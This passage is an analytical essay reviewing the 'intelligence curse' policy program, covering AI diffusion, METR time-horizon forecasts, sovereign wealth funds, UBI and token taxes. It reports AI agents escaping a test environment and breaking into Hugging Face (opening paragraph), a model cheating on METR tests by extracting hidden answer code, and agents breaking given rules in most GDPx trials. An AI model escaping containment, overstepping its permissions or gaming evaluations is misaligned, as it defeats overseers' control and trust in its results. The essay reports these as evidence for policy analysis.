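The best-known incident since then happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody died, so the incident most closely matches the first row. Drago and Laine added that those responsible might call an incident a glitch even if a model had acted intentionally. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar accusation in *AI #178*, arguing that OpenAI wanted to present the break-in largely as a problem of infrastructure and safeguards, when the real problem was that its models would break rules to complete a task.

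The forecast that policy would not change was less accurate. In May, before the break-in, the White House had indefinitely postponed an executive order on AI, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #170*. By October, Jay Clayton was leading a new federal taskforce, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189*. Later that month, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. Mowshowitz described it in *AI #191* as similar to the proposed FRONTIER Act but weaker. The break-in can't explain all of this, since Illinois had already passed a law requiring outside audits of AI developers. But Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, a report from a conference of AI researchers and officials, describes the break-in as a turning point that alarmed people inside the companies and reached the general public.

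So a non-fatal incident probably affected politics more than they expected, though the response has mostly been to regulate companies rather than to put AI under one authority. Their prediction of centralization remains untested because it was about disasters that kill many people.

Commercial rivalry posed a more direct threat to the spread of AI. Mowshowitz reported that after the release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open model, the White House considered banning Chinese open models from the United States. The forecast leaves out this possibility because it assumes that governments will restrict AI only after something goes wrong.

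Companies also reacted, but only briefly. OpenAI dropped the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and AI executives jointly called for a slowdown, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI launched the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The newer model may well be safer, but a pause of a few weeks gives workers and governments little extra time.

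### Can AI be widespread and still hard to misuse?

Diffuse makes Avert harder because it relies partly on open models. Developers can't switch off an open model that people have already downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. Open models trail the leading ones by only a few months, so defenders have about that long to prepare for a new model's capabilities before open models match them.

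This problem is easier to manage in biology than in computing, where an attacker needs only a computer. Someone who wants to make a virus still needs materials and laboratory skill, so a government can monitor DNA orders without deciding who may use AI. That is surveillance, but it affects far fewer people than requiring a license to run a chatbot would.

Drago and Laine think the biggest technical risk in cybersecurity may be old software in the hands of organizations with little expertise. In October 2026, for example, an accidental leak exposed a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, a day before a fix was available. Mowshowitz expected that many small websites would never recover. A bank can install a fix within hours, but a shop whose website nobody maintains may stay exposed for years. Good defenses therefore also have to reach the people least able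 to install them.

Drago and Laine argue in a footnote that spreading AI is itself a defense, because an AI system that tried to take over would have a harder time if everyone else also had capable AI. This works only if no system improves much faster than the rest. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes an investigation at Anthropic by METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. It also estimated that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Some of the models behind this estimate were internal ones that the public could not use. If companies keep their best models to themselves, everyone else will be defending themselves with weaker AI.

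### Tools that still need a person

The first stage of Diffuse is augmentation. Drago and Laine want developers to shift their focus from agents that do a whole job to systems that do parts of it. An agent has to choose goals, understand its situation, make plans and carry them out. AI could do some of these tasks and leave the rest to a person. They compare that person to a chief executive, who is useful even though someone else in the company does each task better. They also want better interfaces, including augmented-reality glasses and devices that read brain signals without surgery, so that people can direct AI without slowing it down.

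Augmentation is meant to preserve the economic motive for investing in people. If well-trained people produce more with AI tools than badly trained people do, employers gain by training their workers and the state gains by educating its citizens.

Whether an AI tool that makes workers more productive preserves their jobs depends on demand. Suppose two analysts, each earning $50,000, write 100 reports a year between them. With a $5,000 AI tool, one analyst can write all 100, so the cost falls from $100,000 to $55,000. If the lower price leads customers to order 300 reports, the company needs three analysts. If they still want 100, one analyst loses her job. Once an AI agent can write the 100 reports alone for $20,000, the company no longer needs the remaining analyst or the tool.

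Developers also have an incentive to automate well-paid human work, because they can charge almost as much as the salaries they replace. Drago and Laine suggest that AI companies will have less reason to automate tasks that people do very well and cheaply. That may be true, but this protection would depend on workers' pay staying low.

*The Intelligence Curse* offers some evidence that companies can make money from AI that augments workers. In April 2025, the fastest-growing AI start-up was Cursor, a coding tool that left the programmer in charge. It also expresses the hope that developers would use their scarce computing power to sell useful products instead of automating AI research. Anthropic's accelerating research suggests that a developer can do both.

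They concede that AI tools may help the most talented people most, but argue that states would still invest in people to find the exceptional ones. Such a state would not necessarily invest in everyone. Suppose an extra year of school costs $15,000 per pupil, and one pupil in 1,000 later pays $5 million more in tax because of it. Teaching all 1,000 costs $15 million, so the state loses $10 million. If a test can pick out ten pupils who include the exceptional one, teaching only those ten costs $150,000 and still brings in $5 million. A state that followed this incentive would run a few excellent academies and neglect the other schools.

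### Would an AI agent still need its owner?

For the longer term, Drago and Laine propose user alignment, which means training an AI agent on one person's detailed preferences and judgment. The agent would work on that person's behalf, and she would receive the income. The state would tax her on that income instead of taxing the agent's activities.

A hypothetical bookkeeper, Ana, looks after 20 restaurants in her town. She knows which owners pay late in winter and which suppliers make mistakes on their invoices. She trains an AI agent on ten years of her emails and accounts. It serves 200 restaurants and earns her $70,000 a year after computing costs. At a tax rate of 25%, the state collects $17,500.

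Whether this gives the state a reason to invest in Ana depends on why the agent earns money. If the agent would soon make mistakes without what she learns on her visits to the restaurants, her skill and health still affect tax revenue. If it has already learned all it needs, the $70,000 is a return on property. The state would then collect the same tax if Ana were badly educated or ill, or if someone else owned the agent, so her work would give her no leverage even though she had an income.

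One way to measure her continuing contribution would be to let the agent run for a year without her. If its earnings fell from $70,000 to $56,000, her contribution would be worth $14,000 a year. If they fell only to $69,000, her contribution would be worth $1,000, and she would be an owner rather than a worker.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, give reasons to expect a large fall. They draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets outperform central planners because useful knowledge is scattered among many people. Someone may hear her neighbors wish for a coffee shop long before any company notices the demand. Language models tend to give a bland average of what is online, and a central AI system would need cameras and microphones everywhere to learn what people know locally.

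This is a good argument against central planning, but a weaker one for the lasting value of human work. Hayek's point implies that something has to gather local knowledge, but not that a person must do it. The restaurants' payment software could detect late payments by itself. Training a personal agent also records much of the knowledge that made Ana hard to replace. Her customers could save the agent's answers and use them to train a copy. If other bookkeepers had similar agents, competition would push the price down toward the cost of computing. The agent would stay valuable only if Ana kept supplying it with something that customers wanted and competitors couldn't get.

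Ana would also need an agent she could trust without checking everything it did. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of AI agents on long, realistic tasks. Models broke at least one rule they had been given in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (Tamindir, 2026). An agent that broke tax rules for 200 restaurants could cost Ana far more than she earned from it.

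Drago has a commercial interest in this idea. He and Laine ended their essay on Hayek by announcing plans to build models aligned to individuals, and Drago's company, Workshop Labs, took up that work. It developed Garden, a personal AI that trains on a user's emails, documents and calendar and keeps learning as new ones arrive. The company promises "AI that makes you irreplaceable", but it describes a private assistant that learns the user's style and alerts her to important things. An agent that found her paid work would be a much bigger step. The company's interest is a reason to look for evidence that people with such agents earn more, and continue to earn more after the agent has learned from them. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

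Workshop Labs has since joined Thinking Machines, an AI company led by Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines also emphasizes tools that work with people over full automation. Its deal with Nvidia suggests that decentralization will be hard, since even a company that wants to help individuals needs a huge supply of Nvidia's chips.

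### Who would own the data, the computers and the models?

Several other proposals in Diffuse would affect who receives the income from AI, whether or not anyone still needed human work. In an interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished as *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, Drago recommends investing in open-source AI, so that competition keeps model owners from collecting large rents. He also wants people to keep control of their valuable data.

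Open models would keep AI cheap, which matters because a mid-range price could be the worst for ordinary people. Drago and Laine imagine a system that does a skilled job for $20,000 a year. An employer would save money by buying it, but few of the people it replaced could afford it. A lower price would let them use it too, though they would be competing with everyone else who had it.

Individuals may find it harder to profit from their data than Drago suggests. Suppose a company wants soil records from 1,000 farms to train a farming model. Once 900 farmers have sold theirs, the last 100 sets of records add little, so the remaining farmers can't demand much. Each farmer therefore has a reason to sell early, even though a cooperative that negotiated for all of them could get a better price. Drago and Laine do warn against selling a lasting advantage cheaply in a one-time deal.

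They would also like people to run AI on their own computers, so that no company could cut them off or read their data. But this costs more, because a chip in someone's home might run for an hour a day, while one in a data center can serve many customers for 20 hours, spreading its price over 20 times as much work. They suggest confidential computing as a compromise, in which a person rents chips in a data center but the hardware hides her data from the company that owns them.

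Lastly, Drago and Laine want governments to ban AI systems from owning assets or shares and from serving as executives or board members. The law already mostly prevents this, since AI systems are not legal persons, and Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be human. An explicit ban would make these restrictions harder to erode. But a human director could still approve whatever an AI system recommended, and one person could legally own ten million agents. The ban would therefore do more to keep AI systems from becoming owners than to spread ownership among people.

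### How much time is there?

Augmentation can work only until AI does the whole job, and Drago and Laine used METR's measurements to estimate how long that might take. METR times human experts on tasks, mostly in software, and then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

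In April 2025, they estimated from this trend that AI would be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in almost seven years, and year-long tasks in almost nine. They thought breakthroughs would probably shorten these times, but still expected people to have "at least a few years". Their estimate for month-long tasks seems to count all of the roughly 730 hours in a month, including nights and weekends. The best 80% horizon at the time was about 15 minutes, so reaching 730 hours would take 11.5 doublings, or 6.7 years at seven months per doubling. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take only 5.5 years.

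Progress has been faster than that trend. By May 2026 the 80% horizon had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It had grown twelvefold in about 15 months, doubling roughly every four months. A working month of 167 hours is about 54 times as long as the May 2026 horizon, so reaching it would take about 5.75 more doublings.

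| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Calendar month (730 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 23 months, around April 2028 | 32 months, around January 2029 |
| 7 months | 40 months, around September 2029 | 55 months, around December 2030 |

These dates rely on extending the trend well beyond what METR could measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of those 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Errors in the starting point matter less. METR (2026) estimated that imprecise task times might make 80% horizons about 20% too low, though the error could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. A 20% correction would bring the forecast forward by only about a month.

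Some models also cheat on tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts attempts that involve cheating.

On 20 November 2026, METR published newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If the week refers to 50% reliability, METR's usual headline figure, the 80% horizon is probably closer to eight hours, because it has typically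 been about a fifth as long. At the reported doubling rate, models would then complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in early 2028, close to the earliest date in the table. If the week is already an 80% horizon, they would do so in mid-2027.

A long horizon in software doesn't mean AI can do most jobs. METR compares models with people who are new to a project, such as a freelancer, rather than with an employee who knows the business. Its tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check. This supports Drago and Laine's expectation that AI will take longer to master vague work that depends on context. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If horizons double every four months, that gap is a delay of about two years.

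Tests of more realistic work show less impressive results. Tamindir reported that the best model completed 12% of the tasks on GDPx, which have an eight-hour limit, and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores, but they don't obviously explain the failures in law. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks its models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. The data cover just four months at one company, but they come from real work, which METR's tasks only approximate.

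People in jobs that depend on context and judgment may therefore have considerably longer than programmers. But the time for programmers has shrunk a great deal since April 2025, and the plan depends on people using the time they have to acquire a share of the AI economy. Someone who invests $5,000 a year for 20 years puts in $100,000, which at a 5% return pays at least $5,000 a year. With only two years, they would put in $10,000, which pays about $500 a year.

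## Could redistribution and stronger institutions protect people?

Few people could save enough in two or three years to live on the returns, so most would depend on what governments did with the income from AI. In Democratize, the third part of their program, Drago and Laine propose ways to keep governments answerable to people whose work has lost its value. They think a stable democracy could override the owners of capital, but only if its leaders are hard to corrupt and its legislature can get things done.

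### What would citizens be able to enforce?

The program mixes new software with ordinary political reform. A hostile government could undo some of these measures much more easily than others.

| Measure | What citizens would gain | How a later government could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign finance and anti-corruption laws | Politicians who depend less on rich donors | Repeal the laws or stop prosecuting |
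| Faster courts and legislatures | A chance to stop an unlawful decision before it does much harm | Appoint loyal judges or ignore their rulings |
| AI tools that report what citizens want | A clearer way to make demands | Stop reading the reports |
| AI tools that audit the government | Evidence of corruption | Withhold the records |
| A public fund that owns shares in automated companies | Income, and perhaps votes at shareholder meetings | Cut the payments or spend the fund |
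| A constitutional duty to meet basic needs | A claim that courts can enforce | Amend the constitution or ignore the courts |

The tools for reporting citizens' wishes would protect people least. Drago and Laine imagine a politician using an AI system to learn as much about voters as Tocqueville, who wrote a famous study of American democracy in the 1830s, could have learned by spending a year among them. A minister who wanted to help laid-off accountants could find out what they needed, but a hostile minister could use the same system to find out which towns were close to revolt.

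Auditing tools would be harder to take away because private groups could run them. An AI system could track which companies had lobbied for a bill and work out what changes they wanted. It could also check an agency's confidential files and report only whether the agency had followed the law. But these tools would be useless if the government stopped keeping honest records. Drago and Laine also suggest that people could trust language models as neutral advisers because the models have no personal agenda. This fits poorly with their warning that developers will probably train models to follow a corporate statement of values.

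Faster courts would matter because an executive branch using AI could act long before a judge reviewed its decisions. Australia had this problem with much simpler software. From 2016, the government used an automated system known as Robodebt to demand money from welfare recipients, based on a faulty method of estimating their income. It had demanded money from more than 400,000 people this way by November 2019, when it conceded in court that the method was unlawful. A quicker ruling would have spared most of them, and no new legal right would have been needed.

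Campaign finance reform would be most useful now, while legislators are deciding who should benefit from AI. Leading the Future, a political group backed by AI investors and executives, raised more than $100 million ahead of the 2026 American elections. But the Supreme Court has ruled that the First Amendment protects independent political spending, so strict limits would probably require a constitutional amendment.

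South Africa's constitution gives the government a duty to meet basic needs. In 2000, Irene Grootboom, who was living in a shack, won a case in the Constitutional Court, which found the government's housing program inadequate. She died eight years later, still without a proper house. But in 2002 the same court ordered the government to provide a drug that helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies, and public hospitals began to supply it. Judges can enforce a specific, affordable demand more easily than a general promise, so a constitutional right to a payment of a stated size might protect people better than a right to have their needs met.

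### Why not rely on a basic income?

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Drago and Laine don't oppose it, but they doubt it would arrive in time or last. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 342 million Americans would cost $4.1 trillion a year, nearly 80% of what the federal government collected in the year to September 2025. Some of this money would replace existing benefits. But revenue from wage taxes might fall years before robots brought the growth that Drago and Laine think a UBI would need.

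A universal basic income (UBI) would be easier to fund in a much larger economy. Two percent of American output would give each person about $1,800 a year now, but $18,000 if output grew tenfold. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that existing democracies may continue to serve their citizens for a while even if they no longer need their work. But competition between states could discourage a government from taxing AI companies to pay for a UBI.

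Growth would not solve the problem of dependence. *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* (Huang and Manning, 2025) describes people living on a UBI and "hoping the payments aren't reduced". Saffron Huang of Anthropic and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI fear that a government might introduce a UBI only after the labor market had collapsed, when the people who needed it would have very little bargaining power.

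American law offers people who depend on government payments less protection than they might expect. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, paid Social Security taxes for 19 years. In 1956, the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s and stopped his pension. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that he had no property right to it, because Congress had to be free to change the program. American retirees rely on their votes to protect their benefits, and people living on a UBI could do the same as long as elections still decided who governed.

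A national UBI would also cover only people in the country that paid for it. Call centers and similar businesses in the Philippines employ around 1.8 million people, many of whom serve American companies. If those companies replaced them with AI, the Filipino workers would not receive an American UBI. Drago and Laine fear a global caste system based on country of birth, in which countries would also have less reason to admit immigrants whose work they no longer needed.

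### Has inequality ever fallen peacefully?

Drago and Laine doubt that any government would redistribute wealth on a large scale. They rely on *The Great Leveler* (2017), in which the historian Walter Scheidel attributes past large reductions in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. They conclude that deliberate political choice has almost never reduced inequality by much. They also expect that governments racing to adopt AI will court the owners of capital, though they acknowledge in a footnote that people without jobs could spend all their time on politics.

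Some reforms often cited as peaceful were tied to war, which supports Scheidel. Huang and Manning cite the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans as a reward for fighting in a total war. They also cite the land-grant colleges, which Congress created in 1862, during the Civil War. Their other example, the spread of free primary schools, is better evidence against him, since the northern states built many of these schools in peacetime. Germany also introduced health insurance for workers in peacetime, in 1883, and Britain did the same with old-age pensions in 1908.

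Inequality has sometimes fallen without a catastrophe. Brazil's Gini index fell from about 58 in 2001 to 52 in 2014, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same income and 100 means one person has all of it. Cash payments to poor families contributed to this, but higher pay for low-wage workers contributed more. A country without jobs could still reduce inequality through cash payments, but not through higher wages.

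Scheidel's theory is also about the gap between rich and poor, while the intelligence curse is about whether governments invest in people. When the United States created Medicare in 1965, it gave older people health insurance without taking away anyone's fortune. *The Great Leveler* is therefore good evidence that the owners of AI would keep most of their wealth, but weak evidence that governments would stop looking after everyone else. The peaceful reforms don't show that governments would continue to do so, however, because they happened in countries that still needed most people's work.

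### Payments afterward or ownership beforehand?

Huang and Manning recommend "predistribution", or spreading skills and income-producing property before AI concentrates wealth, instead of redistributing income afterward. They take the idea partly from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society should spread ownership of capital widely because this also spreads political influence. Drago and Laine cite Huang and Manning's article for the case for acting before AGI arrives.

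Under an earlier proposal called the Windfall Clause, an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only once wealth has become extremely concentrated. With a threshold of 1% of world output, a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed about $1.2 trillion. Even Nvidia earns only about $260 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate.

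The predistribution program includes teaching people to use AI and giving poorer regions electricity, internet access and computing power. These measures would help while people were still needed to direct AI, but the skills would lose their market value if AI did everything better. Owning AI assets could help people for longer, and Huang and Manning argue that people could still own them when they no longer worked. They suggest, for example, that a trucking company could give shares to a public fund in return for permission to run driverless trucks, and that the drivers it replaced could receive some of the shares. The company would agree because it needed permission, so the government would have to make the deal before granting it.

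Shares bought early would also be a hedge. If AI companies became more valuable as wages fell, gains on the shares would make up for some of the lost wages. A government that waited might have to pay ten times as much for the same shares. But if competition between AI companies kept their profits low, the shares might never become very valuable. A fund that also owned land, chipmakers and ordinary companies would be safer than one that owned only AI developers.

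Poor people may be unable to keep what they own. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few businessmen later gained control of the most valuable companies. Drago and Laine use Russia's privatization as a warning about economic change that comes too quickly. A fund that individuals could not sell would avoid this problem, but a government could take money from it.

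Alaska's fund, built from the state's oil income, has faced this pressure. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but ordinary law sets the annual dividend. In 1999, Alaskans voted by more than four to one against using the fund's earnings to help balance the state budget. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend by half anyway, to $1,022 per person, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Payments still vary because the state uses some of the fund's money for its budget, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026). Alaskans have received a dividend every year since 1982, but they have not been able to control its size.

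Private accounts aren't entirely safe either. In 2008, Argentina nationalized more than $20 billion in private pension savings and promised the owners state pensions instead. A government can still take income from people who own property, but doing so is harder because it has to change the law in public and may have to pay compensation.

### What would a public fund pay each person?

The most detailed American proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. According to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the largest AI companies would hand over half of their stock in a one-time tax, creating a fund worth about $7 trillion. It would start by paying out 5% of its value each year. With a population of 342 million, the annual payment per person would be

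$7 trillion × 0.05 ÷ 342 million ≈ $1,020.

The table keeps the payout rate and the population the same and changes the value of the fund.

| Situation | Value of the fund | Annual payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| The bill's estimate | $7 trillion | $1,020 |
| Share prices fall by a third | $4.7 trillion | $680 |
| Share prices double | $14 trillion | $2,050 |
| The fund pays for a UBI of $1,000 a month | $82 trillion | $12,000 |

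In the last row, the companies would have to be worth about $164 trillion in total, roughly five times what the United States produces in a year. At current prices, the payment would help but would replace only about 2% of a $50,000 salary.

The fund would also need cash. OpenAI expects to spend more than it earns through 2030, so it is unlikely to pay its shareholders much, and the fund might have to sell shares. If share prices did not rise, selling 5% of its remaining shares each year would halve both the fund and the payment in about 14 years. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government's budget would be protected, but the payments would still shrink.

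The bill would give citizens some control as well as income. A commission would manage the fund and use its shareholder votes to block corporate decisions it thought would hurt the public. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This would make it harder for one party to capture the commission, though a president whose party controlled Congress could still gain a lot of influence over it.

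Public ownership might also make people less willing to restrain AI companies. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* warns that taxpayers would depend on the companies' success even when it came from replacing workers. A person who still had a job might oppose a safety rule that cut her dividend. The extra $1,020 in dividends would do little for someone who had lost a $50,000 salary.

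### How far have public funds got?

By late November 2026, the federal government owned shares in many companies, but it had no fund that paid citizens an income from AI.

| Proposal or policy | What it would give citizens | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | About $1,000 a year each, and votes through a commission | Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 18 June 2026 |
| Trump's sovereign wealth fund | Not specified | Trump ordered a plan in February 2025, but officials had released no details by June 2026 |
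| Federal stakes in private companies | No direct payment | The government has announced 43 deals |
| A federal stake in Nvidia | Not specified | Trump has discussed it publicly |
| OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund | A share of the growth that AI brings | The company has proposed it |

Sanders's bill would have to pass both houses of Congress and then win the president's signature or survive his veto. It will struggle to pass, according to The New Republic. But most Americans support making AI companies hand over half their stock, according to *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026). *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that President Trump was also exploring government stakes in AI companies, which he said would benefit the American people.

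The federal government's stakes in companies are already large. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts total spending at around $30 billion. The government bought its stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, and its value rose as high as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the administration acquired its holdings without approval from Congress. Trump said on 23 November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but was worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading.

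These stakes could help bring about the intelligence curse. If the profits go into the general budget, the government gains income that doesn't depend on its people's work, as an oil state does. Citizens would gain leverage only if a law guaranteed them a share of the money or a say in how the government used it. The government also regulates many of the companies it partly owns, so a strict rule could reduce the value of its shares. A large public fund can also make a ruler stronger. Reason points out that Vladimir Putin has drained Russia's wealth fund to pay for the war in Ukraine.

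### Could governments tax the use of AI?

*Position* proposes to tax tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies usually measure and bill for their services. A 10% tax would raise $0.10 from a customer's $1 bill. The revenue would go to the country where people used the AI, so countries without AI companies would receive some too. The tax would also be harder to avoid than a tax on profits, which multinational companies can move to countries with low rates.

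The company that supplied the computing power would check how many tokens an AI company had sold. If the supplier could not count them, it would apply a rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would examine the AI system from the inside. But people can run open models on their own computers, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem. A single rate would also be unfair because the same sentence may use more tokens in one language than in another.

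In their paper, Irwin, Wu and Barez use rentier states to support their call to pass the tax before governments lose the incentive to do so. The warning about timing is reasonable, but they claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman.

A more serious problem is that the tax would apply only to AI that consumers buy, to avoid discouraging investment. A household that spends $240 a year on a chatbot would pay $24. An employer that pays $10,000 a year for a system that replaces a $50,000 employee would pay nothing, although the government might lose $12,500 in income and payroll taxes. Even if the tax covered business use, a 10% rate would recover only $1,000. Irwin and colleagues want automation taxes to remove companies' incentive to choose AI over human workers, but this exemption would leave that incentive in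 place.

The token tax also would not help the call center workers in Manila. If an American bank replaced them with AI, it would use the AI in America, so the Philippines would receive none of the revenue. And if ordinary households stopped earning and spending, a tax on consumer purchases would raise less money. The paper calls for more research on such taxes, so a working token tax is probably not close.

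### Bargaining over information

People might not need a new tax if AI companies had to pay them for the information they produce. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers, artists and other producers of information negotiate with AI companies as groups. Information is expensive to produce but almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero. Most of the profit then goes to whoever can collect and process the most information.

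Organizations that represented many producers would bargain over how AI companies could use the information, what they had to disclose about its use, and how much they would pay. A group of newspapers, for example, could refuse to license new articles until a developer agreed to share some of its revenue. Antitrust law might treat competing newspapers that agreed on terms as an illegal cartel, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to create "safe harbors" for such groups. They also want researchers to find ways to measure how much each source of data contributes to a model.

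Vincent and colleagues prefer bargaining to relying on regulation alone because AI companies have so much political influence. Contracts would give producers rights they could enforce in court, and the threat to withhold new information would work even if the government was indifferent. But the threat would work only while AI companies couldn't easily get the information elsewhere. The companies could keep using what they had already collected, and AI systems might eventually do much of the reporting and research themselves. Bargaining would also do little for people whose jobs produced no valuable data.

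### Who would pass these laws?

Nearly all these remedies need help from the governments and companies whose incentives, according to the argument, are failing. Even collective bargaining needs changes to antitrust law. Only a government that cared enough about its people would create a generous fund, and that government might not need the fund to make it behave well.

The objection is not decisive while the incentives remain, and in 2026 governments still depend on taxes from people's work and companies still need employees. The Writers Guild of America, for example, won limits on Hollywood studios' use of AI in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, because the studios still needed writers.

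Promising to share a windfall also costs less before anyone knows who will get it. If an AI company thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of a $1 trillion windfall, promising now to give away a fifth of it costs $20 billion on average. Once the company has the money, the same promise would cost $200 billion, so it would have far more reason to lobby against having to make one. Politicians who expect to leave office within ten years likewise give up little by restricting what their successors can do.

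Some AI companies already favor sharing the gains. OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund before Sanders announced his bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. But Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection in return from regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A fund would be a bad deal for the public if the companies gave up some shares in exchange for weaker rules.

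An early promise helps only if a later government can't easily break it, and the strongest legal protections are the slowest to obtain. An amendment to the US Constitution needs approval from two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In 1971, the states took just over three months to ratify the amendment that lowered the voting age to 18, but they have ratified no amendment that Congress has proposed since. Congress could create a fund much faster by ordinary law, but a later Congress could abolish it the same way.

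Congress could start with an ordinary law and seek a constitutional amendment once people had come to rely on the fund's payments. Until then, the recipients could provide some protection. If 342 million people received a payment every year, a party that abolished it would lose votes, though Alaska's experience suggests that a government might still reduce it. Even an amendment would protect the payments only while officials, and any automated forces that replaced them, obeyed the courts.
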